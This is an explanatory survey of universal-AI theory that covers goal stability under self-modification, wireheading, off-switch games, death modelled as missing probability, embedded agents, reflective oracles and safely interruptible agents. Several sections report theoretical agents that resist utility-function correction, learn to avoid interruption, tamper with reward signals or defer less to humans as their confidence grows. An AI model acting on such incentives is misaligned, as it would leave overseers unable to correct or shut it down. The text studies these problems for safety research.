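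Theorem 16 shows that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose an agent that has acted optimally so far considers a successor that would make a mistake after some possible observation. The successor is worse after that observation and no better after any other. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so the successor has a lower expected value and the agent does not choose it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, which leaves open whether other optimal policies modify themselves harmfully.

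The guarantee applies only to histories that the agent can reach. It also requires the agent to know which of its actions will modify it and to optimise perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) applies the same model to agents that optimise imperfectly. If γ is 0.9, everything that happens more than 66 steps from now is worth at most 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or just under 0.01. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 could therefore adopt a successor that works perfectly for 66 steps and is useless afterwards. If the same agent could not modify itself, it would reconsider at every step and could correct the error before it mattered.

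The theorem also does not prevent wireheading. A realistic chess player will not change its utility function, but if that function scores the reward, the player may still alter the chess program so that it reports a win. *AIXIjs* (2017) includes a demonstration in which an agent searches a grid for a reward dispenser. When a "self-modification" tile comes within its planning horizon of six steps, the agent abandons the search and heads for the tile. Once it gets there, every observation carries the maximum reward, and the agent has no further incentive to do anything useful. Despite its name, the tile changes the agent's observations rather than its utility function, so Everitt and colleagues would class this as wireheading.

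### The cost of a stable goal

A realistic agent has the same reason to protect a bad goal as a good one. If the designers discover that they gave it the wrong utility function and try to replace that function, the agent will judge the replacement by the old one. By that standard, the corrected agent would choose worse actions, so the agent has a reason to resist, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Their theorem covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, but the incentive to block other people's changes comes from the same comparison.

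They see similar trouble in two other cases. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns about human values may modify itself to stop learning. The usual remedy for AIXI's failure to explore enough is to make the agent explore more than it calculates is best, but a realistic agent may remove that feature because the extra exploration lowers its expected utility.

One way around the problem is to give the agent the goal of doing what a human wants, while leaving it uncertain what that is. The goal then never needs replacing, and correction gives the agent information about it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot can carry out an action, shut itself down, or wait for a human to decide whether the action goes ahead. Only the human knows how good the action is. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never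 worse than the alternatives, because the human stops bad actions and permits good ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed human error only with a particular formula for the errors and a bell curve for the robot's beliefs. At AGI-17, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed both restrictions. They represent a fallible human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function, and they show that the robot's best choice depends on just five numbers. Let p be the probability that the action is good, g its average benefit when it is good, and b its average harm when it is bad. Let r₊ be the probability that the human permits a good action, and r₋ the probability that the human stops a bad one. Shutting down is worth 0, and the other choices are worth

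$$\text{act}=p\,g-(1-p)\,b,\qquad \text{wait}=p\,r_+\,g-(1-p)(1-r_-)\,b.$$

Waiting is therefore better than acting when the harm the human would prevent, (1 − p)r₋b, exceeds the benefit the human would block, p(1 − r₊)g.

Suppose the action has an 80 per cent chance of being good, and the benefit and the harm are both 10. Acting is worth 6. Waiting for the human is worth 7 if the human is right 90 per cent of the time, but only 5 if the human is right 70 per cent of the time. The break-even point is 80 per cent, the same as the robot's confidence in the action. The two are equal whenever the stakes are equal and the human is equally reliable whether the action is good or bad, so a robot that is 99 per cent sure will wait only for a human who is right more than 99 per cent of the time. The robot therefore defers less as it grows more confident, even if its confidence is misplaced. The analysis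 answers the problem of a realistic agent that resists correction, but the answer holds only while the agent doubts itself more than it doubts the human.

Even a perfectly rational human may not be enough if the machine knows things the human does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, gives the example of an AI that writes code to delete files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

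| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best policy is to stop the code on version 1.0 and permit it on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. In the best joint policy, the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which gives an average payoff of 1.75.

This follows from the five numbers. Once the AI sees that the code is legacy, it can predict that the human will be wrong in both cases, stopping the code where it works and allowing it where it fails. Waiting is then worth −0.5 and acting is worth 1. The human is reasoning perfectly but, to a better-informed machine, looks like someone who always chooses wrongly. Giving the human more information does not reliably fix this, because Garber and colleagues also found games in which it makes the AI defer less.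 *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps and looks for an incentive to defer in rewards that the AI learns, rather than in its uncertainty about what the human wants.

### Death as missing probability

Ring and Orseau had to add mortality to AIXI, but a possible model of death was already present in the universal prior, whose predictions can sum to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presented at AGI-16, proposed reading the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. For an environment ν, a history h and an action a, it is

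$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a),$$

where e runs over everything the agent might observe next, including the reward. A policy chooses an action only after an observation, so if no observation arrives, the agent never acts again. Martin and colleagues proved that this kind of death has the same value as entering a state that the agent can never leave and in which every reward is 0. An agent can therefore take death into account without containing any explicit representation of it.

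Adding the same constant to every reward normally does not affect an agent's choices, because it changes the value of every option equally. Here it does, because the value of death stays at 0. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 expects an average reward of 0.7 per step for as long as it lives, on a scale from 0 to 1. Life is worth 7 and death 0, so the agent avoids death. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, the scale runs from −1 to 0, and the same life is worth −3. Death is still worth 0, so the agent now seeks it.

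Martin and colleagues studied an agent that knows its environment and has an action that leads to certain death. They proved that the agent avoids this action if rewards are non-negative and some alternative has positive value, but takes it if rewards are negative. This reversal disappears if the designers model death as an explicit state and shift its reward along with the others. Ring and Orseau's survival result depends on a similar choice, since their simpleton receives the lowest reward on the scale.

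Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could work as a tripwire. They would lead an agent to destroy itself as soon as it could, before it improved itself into a threat. The designers would not have to specify a forbidden act, which a clever agent might find a way around. Martin and colleagues admit that a suicidal agent would be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to die would be difficult. Without an easy way to die, it might, for example, cause harm so that people switch it off.

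AIXI does not know its environment, and the longer it lives, the less it believes that it can die. For example, an agent might start out thinking two environments equally likely, one with a 10 per cent risk of death at every step and the other identical but safe. Each step it survives is evidence for the safe environment. After 20 steps, its belief in the risky one has fallen to about 11 per cent, and its estimate of the risk at the next step is about 1 per cent, even if the true risk is still 10 per cent. Only its own death could correct this estimate, and it cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero along the course of action it takes. It can still believe that other actions are deadly, because an agent that never jumps off a cliff, for instance, never gets evidence that jumping is safe.

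### Death or ignorance

All of this depends on interpreting the missing probability as the chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presented at AGI-25, argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance. Probability is missing because some hypotheses stop making predictions, and no algorithm can find and remove all of them. A hypothesis can stop making predictions without implying that the agent will die. Hutter co-wrote both papers, and the later one reports no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the real chance of death.

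On the ignorance reading, the agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy by its lowest expected utility across these distributions, which is called a Choquet integral. When rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever. Death has the same value, so both readings lead to AIXI's usual value function, and the standard formula is no reason to prefer either one.

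Treating missing probability as death and treating it as ignorance can lead to different choices when the lowest reward is not 0. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half of the remaining probability goes missing each time the agent takes it. Rewards at step t are multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, and the agent should choose action 1. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst case, a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent should choose action 2.

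The attraction to death disappears as well. On the scale from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is a reward of −1 forever, which is worth −10 at a discount of 0.9. The agent whose life is worth −3 now prefers to live, as it did on the original scale, because the worst case shifts with the other rewards. The proposed tripwire would therefore fail in an agent that calculates value this way. AIXI's growing confidence also looks more reasonable, because a hypothesis that repeatedly leaves some probability unassigned should lose weight relative to one that assigns all of it and predicts correctly.

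Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability. They also generalise AIXI to utility functions that score finite histories as well as infinite ones. Designers who still interpret the missing probability as the chance of death can then choose the value of death directly, rather than accept the formula's default of zero.

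## Agents inside their world, and the move into alignment research

Ring and Orseau's survival agent stored its code inside the world, but an infinitely fast computer outside the world still ran that code. A real machine both stores and runs its code inside the world, so a complete model of the world has to include the machine. Researchers call such a machine an embedded agent. AIXI cannot be an embedded agent, even with faster hardware.

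### Why AIXI cannot represent itself

AIXI considers only worlds that a program can simulate. No program can simulate AIXI itself, because AIXI weighs infinitely many programs, including some that never finish. AIXI therefore never considers a world that contains it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suspect that the game is simulating them.

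One possible repair is to let the hypotheses consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program ever stops. With a strong enough oracle, they could describe the original AIXI. But an agent that weighs all of these hypotheses is harder to compute than any of them, so it needs a stronger oracle than they have. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the same gap reappears for every oracle whose answers are deterministic.

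The gap matters because theorems about Bayesian learning usually assume that the agent gives the true environment some positive probability, a condition called a grain of truth. When two AIXIs play a game against each other, each is part of the other's environment, and the condition fails for both. Adding each agent's policy to the other's hypotheses does not solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that a new hypothesis changes an agent's beliefs and therefore its best policy, and the other agent's hypotheses may not include the new policy.

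### An environment that computes its agent

Orseau and Ring presented two papers at AGI-12 that dropped AIXI's remaining idealized assumptions. A real machine, unlike AIXI, stores its memory in the world, where other things can alter it. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) adapts the universal prior to give probabilities to an agent's possible memory states, and shows that in some environments an agent has to act at random to be optimal. In one example, the environment erases the agent's memory after every step and rewards it only for pressing two different buttons in a row. A deterministic agent always acts the same way in the same memory state, so it presses one button forever and earns nothing, while an agent that tosses a coin earns the reward about half the time.

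Orseau and Ring also found that it is hard to guarantee that a memory is trustworthy, even with infinite computing power. An agent can check a memory only against its other memories, which the environment may also have altered.

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) propose what they call the first formal measure of intelligence for fully embedded agents. They define a fully embedded agent as one whose intelligence is computed by the environment, can be modified by it, and is subject to its limits on time and space. The measure combines Legg–Hutter intelligence with Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, which asks for the best program that a given machine can run. It scores a starting program by its expected utility once the environment begins to run it. An agent loses utility by thinking too long, as it does by acting badly, because the environment keeps changing while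 it thinks.

The measure addresses Pei Wang's complaint that AIXI ignores limits on resources, but it does not help anyone find a good program. In Orseau and Ring's most extreme model, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that runs the environment. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

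### Reflective oracles

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, found a way to avoid the endless series of stronger oracles. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given machine, with a given history, would output 1 with a probability greater than some number p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

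The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always outputs 0, and if the oracle always answers no, the machine always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the one case where the oracle may answer at random. Players in a game of matching pennies reach the same kind of balance by randomising, and Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano established a close relationship between reflective oracles and the Nash equilibria of game theory.

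The oracle also fills in missing probability. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle assigns 1 a fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5. The predicted probabilities then always sum to one, so there is no shortfall to interpret as death or ignorance.

At AGI-15, Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor of MIRI used such an oracle to build a version of AIXI. Both the agent and its hypotheses are machines with access to the oracle, so the agent can consider worlds that contain itself and others like it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) used the same device to give agents that play against each other a grain of truth. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extended the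 approach to computable games in general, whether or not the players know the rules.

Reflective AIXI is also easier to approximate than the original is known to be. A program can approximate at least one reflective oracle through a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell when they have settled. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. They think its main limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat the prospect of improving itself. The agents must also share one oracle, and machines built by different companies have no obvious equivalent.

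### Agents that predict their own actions

Wyeth and Hutter also studied a simpler agent, joint AIXI, which needs no oracle. It treats its actions like its observations, as symbols in one sequence, and predicts the whole sequence with the universal prior. It therefore draws conclusions about the world from its own behaviour. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely, and one gave its latest action a probability of 90 per cent while the other gave it 10 per cent. After taking the action, it believes the first hypothesis with 90 per cent confidence, whereas AIXI's beliefs would not have changed.

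Researchers had generally assumed that joint AIXI would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter proved that it can fail in perhaps the simplest possible environment, which returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct series of rewards falls to zero, while the probability that ordinary AIXI's mixture assigns to it stays above a fixed positive level.

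These sequences are incomputable, and the proof lets an adversary choose them. Joint AIXI might never act this way, so the theorem does not settle whether it would learn from its own choices. The failure also depends on the agent's predicted probabilities summing to less than one. If the agent rescales them at every step to sum to one, it learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

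With a reflective oracle, Kusum proved a guarantee that does apply when chance is involved. Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the other bits follow no rule. Kusum compares the predictor with a hybrid hypothesis that applies the rule to the repeated bits and uses the predictor's forecasts for the rest. Because of the oracle, this hybrid is one of the predictor's hypotheses, so the predictor cannot do much worse than it. If the hybrid takes 20 bits to describe, the predictor gives the correct value a probability of one half or less for at most 20 of the repeated bits. The theorem concerns prediction, so it does not show that an agent using the predictor would act well.

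Meulemans and colleagues, a group at Google that includes Hutter, extended self-prediction into a theory of many agents. Each agent holds beliefs about whole universes, including itself and any other agents. A universe with several similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with unrelated agents, so a simplicity prior gives it more weight. The group proved that under such a prior an agent's own policy always carries some information about its environment.

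This changes what the agent does in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. If p is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, whatever it is, the choices are worth

$$\text{cooperate}=3p,\qquad \text{defect}=p+5(1-p)=5-4p.$$

Cooperation is better when p exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. An agent facing an exact copy of itself has a p of 1 and cooperates. Under standard game theory, it should defect because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about the world. Philosophers still dispute this theory. The theorems in their paper show what follows from evidential reasoning, but not whether that reasoning is right.

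They proved that agents with a grain of truth eventually play close to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can be wrong about choices the agent never makes. Convergence to an equilibrium based on the true similarities between agents requires further conditions. They also constructed an alternative to the reflective oracle, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can predict universes whose inhabitants use the same inductor. Their agents model themselves as part of the world but have unlimited time and memory, so they do not meet Orseau and Ring's definition of an embedded agent.

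### From the conferences to the laboratories

Several of the people behind this theory moved into alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Shane Legg, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Jan Leike and Tom Everitt earned their doctorates under Hutter at the Australian National University, and both joined DeepMind. Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021, where he later co-led the Superalignment team, and then to Anthropic in 2024. MIRI was another link between the two fields. The AGI-16 paper on self-modification grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series that local groups ran with MIRI's support. Everitt and colleagues thanked Leike and Orseau for comments on drafts of the paper.

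Orseau also joined DeepMind, where he worked with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI on a problem related to the off switch. Their paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) describes a robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside a warehouse than for sorting boxes inside. It rains half the time, and then a human has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot may therefore learn to stay inside, even though nobody intended this.

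A small example from their proof shows how this happens. An agent can earn 0.9 per step forever in a place where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step on a route where an operator may force it to take an action worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first option is worth 1.8 and the second is worth 2 without interruptions. If at least half of the interruptions take effect, the second is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account chooses the place where nobody can interrupt it.

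Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, rather than as an event in its environment:

$$\pi_{\text{actual}}(a\mid h)=\theta I(h)\,\pi_{\text{int}}(a\mid h)+\big(1-\theta I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

Here I(h) indicates whether someone is trying to interrupt the agent after history h, and θ is the probability that the attempt succeeds. When it succeeds, the agent follows the interruption policy instead of its own policy π. The agent should learn to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

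Whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, values an action by its reward plus the value of the *best* next action. A forced action does not affect this estimate, so Q-learning is already safe to interrupt. A related method called Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, so it learns that interruptions reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong fixed Sarsa by having it learn from the action that its own policy would have chosen. They also proved a weaker, long-run average guarantee for a universal agent in all deterministic computable environments. They used a modified version of an agent that Lattimore and Hutter had designed to explore more, because AIXI explores too little.

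The guarantee for the universal agent requires some interruptions to fail so that the agent can keep exploring. Because θ approaches 1 only slowly, as 1 − 1/log(t + 1), about 7 per cent of attempts would still fail after a million steps, a high failure rate for an emergency button. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct, and they leave open whether every learning algorithm can meet their definition.

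In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), including Everitt, Orseau and Legg, turned these theoretical problems into small computer games. In one game, a version of the delusion box, the agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and can make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head. In another, it can disable a device that would otherwise interrupt it half the time. In a third, it can drink whisky for a reward of 5, after which it acts mostly at random and struggles to reach a gold coin worth 50. Each game has a hidden score that measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues tested two deep-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the games satisfactorily. This was unsurprising in the games where the hidden score differed from the reward, because neither agent was designed to pursue anything other than the reward.

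The whisky game shows a conflict between being safe to interrupt and avoiding harmful self-modification. Q-learning ignores forced actions, which makes it safe to interrupt, but for the same reason it values drinking as if it could still walk straight to the gold afterwards. The ignorant agent in the self-modification theorems makes the same mistake. Sarsa learns how badly it behaves after drinking and avoids the whisky, but it also learns to avoid interruptions. An agent that handles both problems has to tell which changes to its behaviour it should ignore, such as interruptions, and which it should foresee, such as the effects of drinking.

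These researchers brought to alignment mainly a set of problems and a way of studying them, which was to write down exactly what an agent maximises and then work out what it would gain by tampering with its reward, its code or its off switch. They did not bring AIXI itself, the universal prior or most of the guarantees. In 2017, for example, Christiano, Leike, Legg and three colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Developers later adapted the method to language models. It addresses the problem of specifying a goal, but it relies on neural networks and human judgements and uses no theorem about AIXI.

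### Ideal agents and trained networks

Legg, Hutter, Orseau and Wyeth returned to the theory in Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., June 2026), which uses AIXI as a reference point for what may lie beyond human-level AI. The paper defines superintelligence informally, for instance as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. It does not calculate Legg–Hutter scores, and its forecasts rest on trends in computing power, investment and algorithms. Genewein and colleagues concede that universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

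Genewein and colleagues connect the theory to current methods. Training a language model to predict text also trains it to compress text, and the universal prior represents the limit of compression. Adding planning to a powerful enough predictor would then give something like AIXI. The researchers see this as some, but not conclusive, support for the idea that current methods can achieve a great deal. They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison with a trained model would first give AIXI the same training data.

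Wyeth founded AIXI Labs, a London nonprofit whose job notice lists Hutter as research director. In its announcement, the group makes the stronger claim that agents which learn continually and plan far ahead become more like some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. It acknowledges that this claim needs a more rigorous basis and that it does not know how close the resemblance will become. It wants to prove results about dangers and safeguards for such agents, then test those results on agents built from language models.

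One commenter on the announcement replied that someone could plausibly define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but that there is little reason to think the systems companies actually train will do so. AIXI takes reward as its goal, whereas developers use reward as a signal to produce the behaviour they want and change their methods when the signal fails. They train a model on human text, then reward it over short tasks through a channel that is fairly hard to tamper with. The commenter expects developers to extend these methods only as far as the signal keeps working, which would steer them away from agents like AIXI.

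Trained networks also differ from AIXI in how their behaviour arises. AIXI calculates expected reward before every action, so its definition determines what it will do. Training adjusts a network towards whatever earned reward in the past, and the network may end up following habits or goals that have little to do with reward. A theorem about an agent that maximises reward applies to the network only if the network has learned to maximise reward. The guarantees transfer even less readily than the warnings. For example, the theorem that realistic agents keep their goals assumes an explicit utility function and perfect optimisation. Leike and colleagues note that policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models by reinforcement, are not safely interruptible without modification.

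Defenders of the theory have a more modest reply that does not depend on convergence. Textbook theories of reinforcement learning usually assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, which excludes the catastrophes that safety research is about. Wyeth argues that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to include the problems of aligning a superintelligence. In *AIXI Agent foundations*, he also argues that researchers should state AIXI's supposed flaws precisely within the theory, because some may be repairable or may never arise in practice. His work on joint AIXI supports this, since he found that one widely assumed failure depends partly on how the agent handles missing probability.

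The modest reply justifies using AIXI to find problems and to test whether a proposed safeguard works even in principle. If a safeguard fails for an ideal reward maximiser, better reasoning alone will not make it work for a real one. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular network is a reward maximiser, and AIXI Labs is now hiring people to run them.
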